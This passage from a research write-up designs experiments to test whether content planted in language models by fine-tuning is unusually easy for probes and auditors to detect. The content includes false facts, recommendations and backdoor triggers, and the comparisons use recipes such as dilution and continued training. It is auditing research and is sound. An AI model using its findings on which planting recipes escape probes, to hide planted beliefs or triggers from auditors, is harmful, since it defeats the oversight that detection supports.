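A language model can also build new content from old representations. Llama 3.3 already represented baking before anyone trained it to prefer cold butter, so a planted belief could use directions that the model learned early and that already carry a lot of variance. Lampinen and colleagues' networks started from random weights and had to build both features. The effects of learning order also seemed weaker in transformers trained on one feature at a time than in the simpler networks, at least just before the output, so they may be weaker still in large language models.

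Researchers could test the effect of recency on natural facts, without planting anything. Using checkpoints from a model with open training data, they could compare facts the model learned early with equally complex and common facts it learned late. If the late facts have smaller variance shares, as in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, but planted facts have larger ones, recency does not explain why the planted facts are prominent. If the late natural facts also have larger shares, recency remains a plausible explanation.

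In the small networks, the variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after it had been learned, especially while the network was learning the hard one. If language models behave similarly, continued training on new material could increase a planted property's variance share while removing the constant offset. The content might then appear to be fading when the logit lens and steering are applied to average differences, even as it became easier to find with methods that look for high-variance directions. An important difference is that the small networks were still being trained on the easy feature, whereas a planted model in continued training would no longer be trained on its planted content.

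### Evidence on planted content

No published study appears to have compared the effective rank or variance share of matched planted and natural content. The closest measurements each cover only part of the comparison.

*Behemoth* (2026) measured a planted change in a small model trained on synthetic data. After full fine-tuning to override a single fact, fewer than 40 of 256 possible directions accounted for 95% of the change in a layer's weights. This looks compact compared with noise, since Altaf's random matrices needed around two-thirds or more of their directions to reach 90%. But *Behemoth* counts the directions in weights needed to reach a threshold, which is different from Roy and Vetterli's measure. The result also doesn't show how many directions a model uses when it learns a single fact in ordinary training.

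*Astra* measured activations, but for ordinary fine-tuning tasks. Their effective rank, summed over all layers, rose after fine-tuning with both standard LoRA and the paper's own method. Fine-tuning therefore does not always compress a model's activations overall, though the total could rise even if one planted property were represented very compactly.

Wang and colleagues' LoRA add-on moved activations along nearly the same line for every token, which is the most direct sign of a compact planted representation. But low rank is informative only if the training method allowed a higher rank, so full fine-tuning would be a fairer test.

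Szablewski and colleagues have released their models and training data, so a first measurement should be fairly easy. Researchers could run the integrated and demonstration-trained submarine models on the same military prompts, subtract their common ancestor's activations, and compare the effective rank of the differences. If compactness explains the 20-fold gap in the two models' logit lens scores, the demonstration-trained model should have the lower effective rank, and higher scores should generally go with lower effective rank among the other variants too.

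If the two effective ranks are about equal, compactness is not the reason. The demonstration-trained model's differences might be larger, which effective rank does not measure. Or they might point in directions that the model's final step turns into words about submarines, which would help the logit lens but not necessarily a probe. Comparing the sizes of the differences, and repeating the measurement after rescaling them to the same length, would help distinguish these possibilities.

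That would still compare two planted models. To include natural content, researchers could repeat OLMo 2's preference training without the examples that teach some existing habit, as described earlier, and use the resulting model as the reference for that habit. If the natural habit is about as simple and common as the planted one but has a much higher effective rank, this would be the first direct evidence that planting produces unusually compact representations. If the two have similar effective ranks and variance shares but the planted habit is still easier to find, something else must explain the difference, perhaps the constant offset or the wording of the training data.

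## Comparing how many labelled examples a probe needs

Variance share describes how prominent a property is in the activations. Probe sample efficiency, the number of labelled examples a linear probe needs to reach a set accuracy, is closer to a measure of how easy the property is to detect. If planting makes a property easier to find, probes should need fewer examples for planted content than for matched natural content.

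### Why final accuracy hides differences

Researchers usually train a probe on all the labels they have and report one accuracy figure. With enough labels, probes for planted and natural content may both come close to 100%, and researchers then can't tell from accuracy which was easier to learn.

A simple model shows how much this can hide. Suppose each activation contains 2,048 numbers, and the average activations for "yes" and "no" texts each lie s standard deviations from their midpoint, with equal noise in every direction. A probe estimates the line between the two averages from n labelled examples, half of each kind. If we already know the midpoint, the probe's accuracy on new texts is roughly:

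accuracy ≈ Φ(s² ÷ √(s² + 2,048 ÷ n))

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above the mean. The term 2,048 ÷ n comes from errors in the estimated line and shrinks as the number of examples grows. With unlimited examples, accuracy is 99.4% for s = 2.5 and over 99.99% for s = 5, a difference of less than one percentage point. But to reach 90%, the probe needs about 117 examples when s = 2.5 and about 6 when s = 5.

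### Drawing a learning curve

A learning curve plots a probe's performance on new examples against the number of examples used to train it. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, point out that researchers can use the curve to find either the performance at a given number of examples or the number of examples needed to reach a given performance.

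Comparing representations at a single number of examples can give misleading rankings. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits: the raw pixels, features from a network trained on small photos, and features from an autoencoder trained on the digits themselves. They scored each by its probe's loss, which is high when the probe gives the correct answer a low probability. With 60 labelled digits, the autoencoder's features had the lowest loss, but with 31,936 they had the highest. To reach a loss of 0.1, a probe needed 3,395 examples with the photo network's features and 31,936 with raw pixels, while a probe using the autoencoder's features never reached that loss.

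To compare planted and natural content, researchers could draw the curves as follows:

1. **Choose a property that varies across many items.** A single false claim about oven temperature supplies few independent examples. Researchers could instead plant the occupations of several hundred invented people, and use the occupations of real people as the natural comparator.
2. **Hold out whole topics.** No person or topic in the test set should appear in the training set, or the probe could succeed by memorising individual cases.
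3. **Nest the training sets.** Draw 512 examples, then train on the first 8, the first 16, and so on. Each set contains the smaller ones, so changes along the curve come from adding examples, not from swapping them.
4. **Fix the regularisation rule.** Regularisation penalises large probe weights to limit overfitting, and the best penalty depends on the number of examples. Researchers should choose one rule in advance, such as cross-validation within each training set, and use it for both cases. They should also rescale the activations in the same way, because a given penalty restricts a probe less when the activations are larger.
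5. **Repeat the draw.** With 8 examples, accuracy depends heavily on which 8. Whitney and colleagues averaged over eight random samples at each point on their digit curves, and more would be sensible for very small sets.

### Measuring the gap in doublings

From each averaged curve, researchers can read off the examples needed for 90% accuracy and then compute the gap:

n₉₀ = smallest number of labelled examples at which average accuracy on held-out topics reaches 90%

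gap = log₂(n₉₀ for natural content ÷ n₉₀ for planted content)

Suppose the curves for a yes-or-no property, with equal numbers of each answer, look like this:

| Labelled examples | Accuracy on planted content | Accuracy on natural content |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81% | 54% |
| 16 | 90% | 59% |
| 32 | 94% | 67% |
| 64 | 96% | 76% |
| 128 | 97% | 84% |
| 256 | 98% | 90% |
| 4,096 | 98% | 98% |

The probe needs 16 examples for the planted content and 256 for the natural content, so the gap is log₂(256 ÷ 16) = 4. Researchers would have to double the number of labels four times to find the natural content as reliably. A study that reported only the last row would show no difference.

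A gap of zero means the planted content and the comparison content are equally easy to learn, and a negative gap means the planted content is harder to learn. When training sets double in size at each step, the crossing point can lie anywhere between two sizes, so a gap of one doubling could be an artefact of this spacing. Adding intermediate sizes near the crossing reduces this problem. Repeating the calculation on resampled topics shows how uncertain the gap is.

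When a probe doesn't reach 90% with all the labels available, Whitney and colleagues recommend reporting a lower bound on the gap. If 512 examples aren't enough for the natural content and 16 are enough for the planted content, the gap is more than 5. But the probe may also fall short because the model hasn't learned the natural facts well. If it has learned the occupations of only 70% of the real people, a probe may never reach 90%, however the model encodes those occupations. For both natural and planted content, the test should therefore include only people whose occupations the model outputs correctly.

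The choice of 90% also matters because learning curves can cross. Whitney and colleagues give the example of a representation that contains a noisy copy of the label. A probe can use the copy straight away, but the noise limits its accuracy. With another representation, a probe might need many more examples but then reach perfect accuracy. Planting could plausibly leave a similar rough cue, which lets a probe reach 85% accuracy after a few examples but no higher. Reporting the gap at 75% and 95% too would reveal this.

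### Description-length probing

Researchers can summarise the whole curve instead of choosing a threshold. Voita and Titov do this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) by treating probing as a problem of sending data. Alice has activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She needs few bits if the labels are easy to predict from the activations.

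In the version that is easiest to implement, called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks:

1. She sends the first block without any prediction, which costs log₂ K bits per label when there are K possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction is nearly free and a confident mistake is expensive.
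4. They retrain on the larger set and repeat until Alice has sent everything.

The code length is the total number of bits across all blocks. Suppose there are 512 yes-or-no labels, in blocks that end at the 16th, 32nd, 64th, 128th, 256th and 512th label. The first block takes 16 bits. If the planted content then takes an average of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits per label in successive blocks, its code length is about 83 bits. If the averages for the natural content are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, its code length is about 290 bits. Without a probe, either set of labels would take 512 bits.

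Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a 2018 language model, using probes that predicted each word's part of speech. Accuracy did not reliably rank two of ELMo's layers. Probes on the two layers scored 97.48% and 97.31% with one random seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another. Code length clearly separated the layers with every seed. In the main experiment, it was about 96,000 bits for the better layer and 115,000 for the other.

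Whitney and colleagues show that code length depends on the number of labels, and that rankings can change as more are added. ELMo's lowest layer had the shortest code with 461 examples, but the middle layer had the shortest with 474,838. Their alternative, surplus description length, counts only the loss above a chosen target, so the total stops growing once the probe reaches that target. The simplest precaution when comparing planted and natural content is to use the same number of labels and the same block sizes for both, and to average over several orderings. Code length is then a useful check on the gap at 90%. If the two measures rank planted and natural content differently, the curves probably cross.

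### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it is good at memorising. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as:

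selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On one ELMo layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network could therefore have achieved its score on the real tags largely by memorising, which is a good reason to use linear probes when comparing planted and natural content.

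Hewitt and Liang also found that training on fewer examples could raise a part-of-speech probe's selectivity with little loss of accuracy on the real tags. This suggests the probe needed fewer examples to learn the real pattern than to memorise arbitrary tags. Code length shows the same difference. In ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took about 302,000 bits to send, compared with 173,000 for the real ones.

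The original control task needs adapting when researchers hold out whole topics. If each invented person gets a random label and the test set contains only new people, no probe can beat chance, so the control is uninformative. Researchers should instead base the control on something the training and test sets share, such as the question template or the position of the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one way to do this. Its probes predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning are more likely to do so, and two controls account for position. One gives all activations at the same position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same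 position. All 50 probes in the main experiments scored higher than the shuffled control, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The average gap was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

High accuracy on a control task can come from the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that reached 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the representation can't help a probe learn random tags. Activations encode which word is present, which makes the tags easier to memorise. If a planted model's activations identify invented names more clearly than real ones, the two control scores will differ for this reason, so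 researchers should report both scores as well as the selectivity.

### Running the probe on the model before planting

The label may also be readable from the input alone. If researchers ask a text generator to invent a Brazilian engineer, it will probably choose a Portuguese-sounding name. A probe for nationality could then work on a model that had never seen the planted documents.

Probes on untrained networks can be nearly as accurate as probes on trained ones. Hewitt and Liang ran their linear probe on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings. Its accuracy on part-of-speech tagging was 96.3%, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for the two trained layers, so most of the accuracy came from information about the words themselves. In a similar test, Voita and Titov found accuracies of 97.8% for a trained layer and 95.7% for a random one. The code lengths differed more, at 192,000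 bits for the trained layer and 294,000 for the random one.

Researchers should therefore draw the same learning curve for the original model, before planting, using the same texts, layer and training sets. If the probe needs 20 examples to reach 90% accuracy on the original model and 16 on the planted model, planting has reduced the number needed by only log₂(20 ÷ 16) ≈ 0.3 doublings. If the probe stays at chance on the original model even with every available label, its success on the planted model depends on something that planting added.

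Krasheninnikov and colleagues got a clean baseline by replacing the names of famous people with uninformative ones, either random strings or odd phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse". Their probes scored 50% on the model before fine-tuning, which is chance level.

A natural property usually has no such earlier model, but an early pretraining checkpoint, a copy of the model with random weights, or a classifier trained only on the words can serve as an imperfect substitute. Each would show whether real names reveal more than invented ones. Without this check, a gap in the number of labelled examples needed might reflect only the choice of names.

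### Planted falsehoods and genuine knowledge

The closest published comparison of planted and genuine knowledge comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They planted false facts with synthetic documents and asked whether models represent them like facts learned in ordinary training. The facts ranged from plausible to absurd:

- false versions of events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group
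- false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues planted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a standard truth probe to separate true from false statements, using 200 statements about unrelated entities such as companies and artists, and then applied it to statements about the planted fact. A planted fact passed when the probe labelled the false version true and the real version false.

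All but the most egregious planted facts generally passed at a high rate. False facts supplied only in the system prompt also did well, even though models often abandoned them when challenged. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a planted fact resembles something the model learned in pretraining.

The format of the statements also affected the results. When Slocum and colleagues used short chats instead of multiple-choice questions, the probe often favoured the false version in the original model too. They suggest the probe may generalise less well to chats. Without the original model for comparison, some of this preference for the false version would have looked like an effect of planting.

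A stricter test used adversarial probes to look for any direction that separates planted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not planted. Each fact was the basis for a set of true and false statements, called a domain. They trained a linear probe on 59 of the 60 domains to tell true statements from false ones, tested it on the remaining domain, and repeated this for each domain.

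This probe correctly identified most planted falsehoods as false. The exceptions were the most plausible ones: all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues conclude that these facts are linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one probing method at one layer, since the probe could have missed a direction that separates them. Still, the result shows that even a probe trained on dozens of other planted facts can fail to detect planted content.

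The false baking facts, including the 450°F oven, belong to the egregious group. Many of the experiments discussed so far use these facts, which may be easy to find partly because they contradict what the model had already learned.

Without the planted true facts, a probe could identify planted falsehoods by a mark left by the synthetic documents or by recent training, whether or not the model represented those falsehoods as false. The true facts came from the same document pipeline, so they should carry the same mark, but their correct versions are labelled "true". A probe that relied on the mark would get them wrong. The true facts serve much the same purpose as sham planting.

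When Slocum and colleagues removed the planted true facts, the probe got better at catching false claims about events before the cutoff, although two of the five still passed to a substantial degree. All the claims about events after the cutoff still passed. So planting leaves a detectable mark unrelated to truth, but the mark was not enough to expose the most plausible false claims. Both versions of the test are useful, because including the true facts shows whether the model represents the falsehood differently from a truth, while leaving them out is closer to the position of an auditor, who can use any clue.

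The control may be incomplete. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers examined the 20 components most aligned with a probe trained on all 60 domains. Some responded to false statements, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things described as normal or traditional. The synthetic documents use words for surprise much more often than web text does, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this difference. Documents about true facts would cancel the cue only if they used such words equally often.

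Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and tested whether a probe could separate planted falsehoods from truths, so their results don't show whether a planted property takes fewer examples to learn than a natural one. A model might represent a planted fact as hypothetical, which would make it distinguishable from a truth, even if a probe needs as many examples to read its content as it needs for natural content. A planted fact that a probe can't distinguish from a truth might still have a particularly clear representation, which a probe could learn from fewer examples.

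Their materials could be used for the missing test. Researchers could train one truth probe only on planted facts and another only on facts from ordinary training, starting with 2 domains each and adding more, and compare how many domains each probe needs to reach 90% on new domains of the same kind. They should count domains rather than statements, because 40 questions about Roman concrete are not 40 independent examples. The test would also require planting more facts, since 20 of each kind may be too few to reach 90%.

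### Recency as a confound

Planting can leave a trace of when the model learned something. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on six datasets in sequence, and their probes could tell early-learned items from late-learned ones. The test items were people left out of the probes' training data, so the result did not come from memorising individual cases. The probes' accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the labels or mixed all six datasets from the start of fine-tuning.

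The signal can be easy to read even when it accounts for little of the variance. In one analysis, a plane that captured most of the differences between the six datasets' average activations accounted for only 1.13% of the overall variance.

This is a problem whenever the label coincides with the time of learning. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect false beliefs, using planted falsehoods as the "false" examples and facts from pretraining as the "true" ones. The probe could pass the 90% threshold just by detecting which items the model learned recently. The n₉₀ would then measure how easily a probe detects recency rather than false belief. Planted content is especially prone to this problem because neighbouring datasets were easier to tell apart when both were recent than when both were old.

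Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their probes on thousands of people, so their experiments do not show how large this effect would be on a learning curve, or whether a probe could learn to detect recency from 16 examples.

Matching simple statistics is unlikely to solve the problem. Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced early and late items on the size and distribution of their activations, and separately on measures of the model's confidence. At most token positions, the probes did about as well on the balanced data as on random subsets of the same size. Random subsets are a useful control in any such test because discarding examples lowers accuracy by itself.

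A better solution is to make recency useless for predicting the label. In the example of invented people, researchers would plant engineers and non-engineers in the same shuffled dataset, so both are equally recent. The natural probe would likewise use only real people. Each probe then has to detect occupation rather than when the model learned about someone.

If researchers must combine planted and natural items in one training set, they can adapt the shuffled control from the work on written reasoning. They would shuffle the labels separately within the planted and natural items, which leaves the proportion of each label in each group unchanged. If the probe does as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, it has learned only which items were planted.

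## Putting the controls into one experiment

Each control described so far tests only some explanations, so researchers would learn most by applying several to the same set of models. Szablewski and colleagues came closest to doing this, but they had no natural comparators, and their integrated models differed from the others in dilution as well as timing. The design below addresses both problems with a model small enough for a university group to train.

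### The models

The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 is a good choice because its training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. After pretraining, it went through a supervised stage, in which it learned to imitate good answers, and then preference training. In this design, the "finished model" is the copy saved after preference training. Researchers would plant three properties in separate models:

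| Property | Planted content | Natural comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Whether each of 600 invented people is a scientist | The same for real people |
| Location | Whether each of 600 invented towns is on the coast | The same for real towns |
| Recommendation | Whether the assistant recommends each of 600 invented products | The same for real products |

Researchers can search the open training data for real names that appear about as often as the invented ones will. The third property is a behaviour rather than a fact. This variety matters because Szablewski and colleagues found that the ranking of training methods rarely carried over from one planted behaviour to another.

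The planting data are short question-and-answer demonstrations, and all the training updates all the weights. There are four recipes:

- Narrow fine-tuning: train the finished model on the demonstrations alone.
- Diluted: train the finished model on the same demonstrations mixed with the original data from the supervised stage, so that the demonstrations make up 2% of the total.
- Integrated: go back to the model as it was before the supervised stage, train it on that same mixture, then repeat preference training.
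- Narrow followed by continued training: take the narrow model and train it further on the ordinary 98% of the mixture, then on the preference data.

The diluted and integrated models are trained on identical mixtures, so they differ in when the planting happens and what comes after it, but not in dilution. Researchers should check, as described earlier, that the integrated models start from a true ancestor of the finished model.

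Each seed should have its own invented names and newly written demonstrations, in addition to fixing the usual random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. All four recipes should use the same names and demonstrations for a given seed. Three properties, four recipes and three seeds make 36 planted models.

Researchers would also train one sham for each recipe and seed, or 12 in total. The sham demonstrations describe other invented people, towns and products without mentioning occupations, coasts or recommendations, so one sham can serve all three properties. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows why shams matter. Khilar scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly a fine-tune's weight changes acted on it. Two unrelated fine-tunes with nothing planted in them produced rankings that correlated at 0.78, so the raw scores mostly reflected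 the original model. The method found planted triggers only after Khilar compared each token's score with its usual score in clean fine-tunes.

### The measurements

For each model, the main measurement is the gap in probe sample efficiency, in doublings, between the planted property and its natural comparator. Researchers should also record the number of labels needed for each property, because the gap can grow even when the planted content is no easier to find. For example, if narrow fine-tuning blurred the model's knowledge of real people, a probe might need 512 labels for them instead of 256, which would widen the gap by one doubling. Running the same probe on a sham would help reveal this, since the sham has had similar training without the planted content.

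Expression rates alone don't show whether two models are comparable. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues describe two models that had the same false baking beliefs and expressed them at the same rate. One repeated itself in ordinary conversation, while the other responded normally. They also found that mixing chat data into demonstrations lowered chat quality in models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection. Dilution can therefore have its own side effects, and every model should be tested on general knowledge and chat quality.

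### Cost and what to cut first

Szablewski and colleagues' preference stage took about 16 H100-hours per model. If a pass through the supervised mixture takes about the same, the 36 planted models and 12 shams would need roughly 1,000 H100-hours, or five days on eight H100s. Pilot runs to match expression rates would add to this. Almost all the compute would go to the other three recipes, since the narrow models need very little.

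If that is too much, researchers should first reduce the seeds from three to two. Before doing so, they should train five or more narrow models for one property and see how much the gap varies. Scores varied little between Szablewski and colleagues' repeated runs, but those runs covered only the baking beliefs. The variation was much larger when Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and repeated one recipe with three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread wider than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

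The next way to reduce the work is to postpone continued training. Its main purpose is to explain a difference between the diluted and integrated models, so it is less urgent if there is no difference. Researchers can save the narrow models and train them further later.

If the experiment has to be made smaller, the three properties should be cut last. With only one property, researchers could learn very little about planted content in general, even if they learned a lot about invented people.

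### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what each explanation predicts and what would count against it. A change is "small" if researchers can show it is less than a doubling.

| Possible reason planted content is easy to find | Comparison | Predicted result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the planting data share a topic | Narrow and diluted | Dilution lowers the gap by several doublings | Dilution makes only a small change |
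| The model learned the content recently | Narrow, before and after continued training | The gap falls while expression stays high | The gap changes little |
| The model learned it after its other representations had formed | Diluted and integrated | The integrated models have a much smaller gap | The gaps are about equal |
| The planting was too strong | One recipe at several expression rates | The gap grows with the expression rate | The gap is about the same at 30% and 80% |
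| The planting text is machine-written | Machine-written and human-written demonstrations | Human-written text gives a smaller gap | Both give about the same gap |
| The planted representation is compact | Effective rank for planted and natural content | Planted content has a lower rank, especially in recipes with large gaps | The ranks are about equal despite a large gap |
| Researchers have a reference model | One detection method, with and without subtraction | The advantage of planted content disappears without subtraction | The advantage remains |

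Testing the effects of planting strength and machine-written text requires extra models, but these can be narrow models that take little compute to train. The last comparison needs a method, such as the logit lens, that can use a reference model. A probe uses only one model's activations, so a large gap in probe sample efficiency would already show that access to a reference model isn't the only reason planted content is easy to find.

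The published evidence on dilution is mixed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, mixing in unrelated data mostly removed the trace but sometimes weakened the planted content. Szablewski and colleagues made eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four.

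### Explanations that need two controls

Some explanations predict the same result for a given control, so researchers need a second control to distinguish them.

Comparing narrow with integrated models changes dilution and timing together, and the diluted models separate the two.

If diluted and integrated models differ, the cause could still be the training that follows early planting rather than the timing of the planting. The continued-training control tests this by giving the narrow models similar later training.

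Dilution can also lower the gap, either because the planted examples no longer dominate the data or because the model learned them less well. Researchers can tell these apart by combining dilution with matched expression rates, training the diluted models longer if necessary. Continued training could likewise remove a temporary trace or erase the content itself, and the relearning test described earlier helps show which.

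The text's style and content are harder to separate. A sham shows what machine-written text does without the target content, but the style could still make that content clearer when it is present. Researchers would therefore need both the sham and a version of the planting with human-written demonstrations.

### The trained model as the unit of replication

Testing 500 prompts on each of three models produces 1,500 results, but these are not independent evidence about a training recipe. If one model happened to learn the planted content unusually clearly, all 500 of its results would be affected.

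Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, illustrate the mistake with a researcher who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Weighing one brain of each sex five times gives ten measurements but almost no information about sex differences. They define the sample size as the number of units that researchers independently assign to a treatment. In their random sample of 200 animal studies that treated parents and measured their offspring, only 22% had clearly replicated this unit. In the experiment described here, the unit is the trained model.

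The size of the problem depends on the intra-model correlation, the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between models. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, give a standard approximation for how much such a correlation inflates the variance of an estimate. Dividing the number of results by this factor gives the effective sample size:

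effective sample size = total results ÷ (1 + (prompts per model − 1) × intra-model correlation)

With a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,500 ÷ (1 + 499 × 0.1), so the results from the three models are about as informative as 29 independent observations. Adding more prompts per model could never raise this above 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30. Cutting the prompts to 50 per model would lower it only to about 25, while adding a fourth model with 500 prompts would raise it to about 39.

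Nobody knows the right correlation for planted models. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, but those studies concern groups of people. Researchers should estimate the correlation from pilot models.

Related prompts cause a similar problem within each model. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analysed a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

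The simplest analysis is to calculate one gap per model and discard the individual prompts. In simulations with no treatment effect, Nugent and Kleinman found that some common tests gave too many false positives when there were few groups. A t-test on the group averages kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5% in every case, although their smallest simulated trials had ten groups.

The experiment needs several properties as well as several seeds. Lazic and colleagues point out that comparing one inbred strain of mice with one outbred strain can't show whether outbred mice are smarter, however many mice researchers test, because any two strains may differ. To support a claim about planted content in general, researchers should average the three seeds for each property and treat the three averages as the data. Treating all nine models of a recipe as independent would support a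 claim about only these three properties.

Sharing names and demonstrations between recipes makes the comparison more precise. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) recommends pairing models that come from the same seed when measuring the effect of an intervention. If two recipes' gaps have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. The paper also offers a way to estimate uncertainty by resampling seeds and test items together, but resampling three seeds gives only ten distinct combinations of seeds, so a t-based interval is a better choice here.

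### Equivalence margins

Suppose the integrated models have an average gap of 0.4 doublings, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 2.2. The gap isn't significantly different from zero, but planted content could still be easier to find. The interval also includes a gap of two doublings, which would mean that natural content needs four times as many labels as planted content.

To show that a difference is negligible, researchers first have to decide what counts as negligible. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing. Researchers choose a lower and an upper margin, then test whether they can reject both a true difference below the lower margin and one above the upper margin. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the margins.

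Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes four possible outcomes when researchers run this test alongside an ordinary significance test:

- the difference is negligible, and not significantly different from zero
- the difference is significant, and researchers can't show that it is negligible
- the difference is significant but negligible, which can happen with very precise data
- the data are inconclusive, because researchers can neither detect a difference nor rule out one that matters

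Only the first and third outcomes can refute an explanation that predicts a large effect. Researchers must set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could widen it until it contains the interval.

A margin of one doubling is reasonable here. Tomek and colleagues suggest choosing a margin by asking how large an effect would have to be to explain the phenomenon. In their example, a drug weakens muscles, perhaps by making them more acidic. If causing that much weakness would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, researchers could treat changes below 0.1 as too small to explain it. Similarly, if planted content needs one-sixteenth as many labels as natural content, a cause that accounts for only one doubling would leave most of the difference unexplained.

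Whether three properties are enough depends on how much their gaps vary. With three averages, the 90% interval extends about 1.7 standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the standard deviation were 0.6 doublings, the interval would be too wide to fit within a margin of one doubling, even if the average gap were zero. With five properties, it would extend only about 0.95 standard deviations on either side.

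### A worked verdict with invented data

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the researchers match expression rates closely and fix a margin of one doubling in advance. Each property column shows the average gap across three seeds.

| Recipe (invented data) | Occupation | Location | Recommendation | Mean gap | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
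| Narrow, then continued training | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.3 to 3.9 |
| Diluted | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 to 3.4 |
| Integrated | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.8 |

The interval comes from the three property averages:

90% interval = mean ± 2.92 × standard deviation ÷ √3

For the integrated models, the standard deviation is 0.23, which gives an interval of 0.4 ± 0.39. This lies entirely within the margin, so the researchers can conclude that integrated content is about as easy to find as natural content. For the narrow models, the whole interval is far above the margin. A probe needs about 16 times as many labels for natural content as for content planted by narrow fine-tuning, but only about 1.3 times as many as for integrated content.

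To compare recipes, the researchers subtract the gaps separately for each property and calculate the same kind of interval for the differences:

| Comparison (invented data) | Mean difference | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow minus diluted | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Narrow minus continued | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Diluted minus integrated | 2.6 | 2.4 to 2.8 |

Dilution causes a statistically significant reduction in the gap (95% interval 0.5 to 1.5). The 90% interval crosses the margin, so the researchers can't say whether the effect is large enough to matter. But they can reject dilution as the main explanation of the gap in late planting, because diluted content is still about eight times easier to find than natural content.

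Timing makes a much larger difference. The diluted and integrated models were trained on the same mixture, but planting the representation earlier lowered the gap by a further 2.6 doublings, and the whole interval for that reduction lies above the margin. This refutes the view that timing doesn't matter once the data are diluted.

The result for continued training is within the margin, so further training alone does little to hide narrowly planted content. Recency is therefore less likely to be the main cause of the narrow models' gap. Later preference training is also less likely to be the only reason the integrated models' content is hard to find, because the continued models went through the same preference training and still had a gap of 3.6.

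Later training might hide diluted content more effectively than narrowly planted content, which researchers could test by giving the diluted models the same continued training. Early planting might also hide content only when the data are diluted. Testing this would require training the model on the planted demonstrations alone just before the supervised stage. Until both tests are done, it would be wrong to attribute 2.6 of the 3.6 doublings between the narrow and integrated models to timing and the rest to dilution, because the effect of each may depend on the other.

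### If expression rates differed

This verdict assumes that the narrow and integrated models learned the planted content equally well. If the narrow models had learned 80% of the planted items and the integrated models only 30%, weak learning could explain the integrated models' small gap.

Testing only the items that a model answers correctly wouldn't fully solve this. If the questions are yes-or-no and the model guesses on the 70% of items it hasn't learned, it will get about half of those right, for a total of about 65% correct. More than half of its correct answers would then be guesses. The probe would train on many labels that the activations may not contain, which would make the planted content look harder to find. Open questions, such as asking for a person's occupation, make lucky guesses rarer.

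A better solution is to train weaker narrow models that have also learned only 30% of the items, and then measure their gap:

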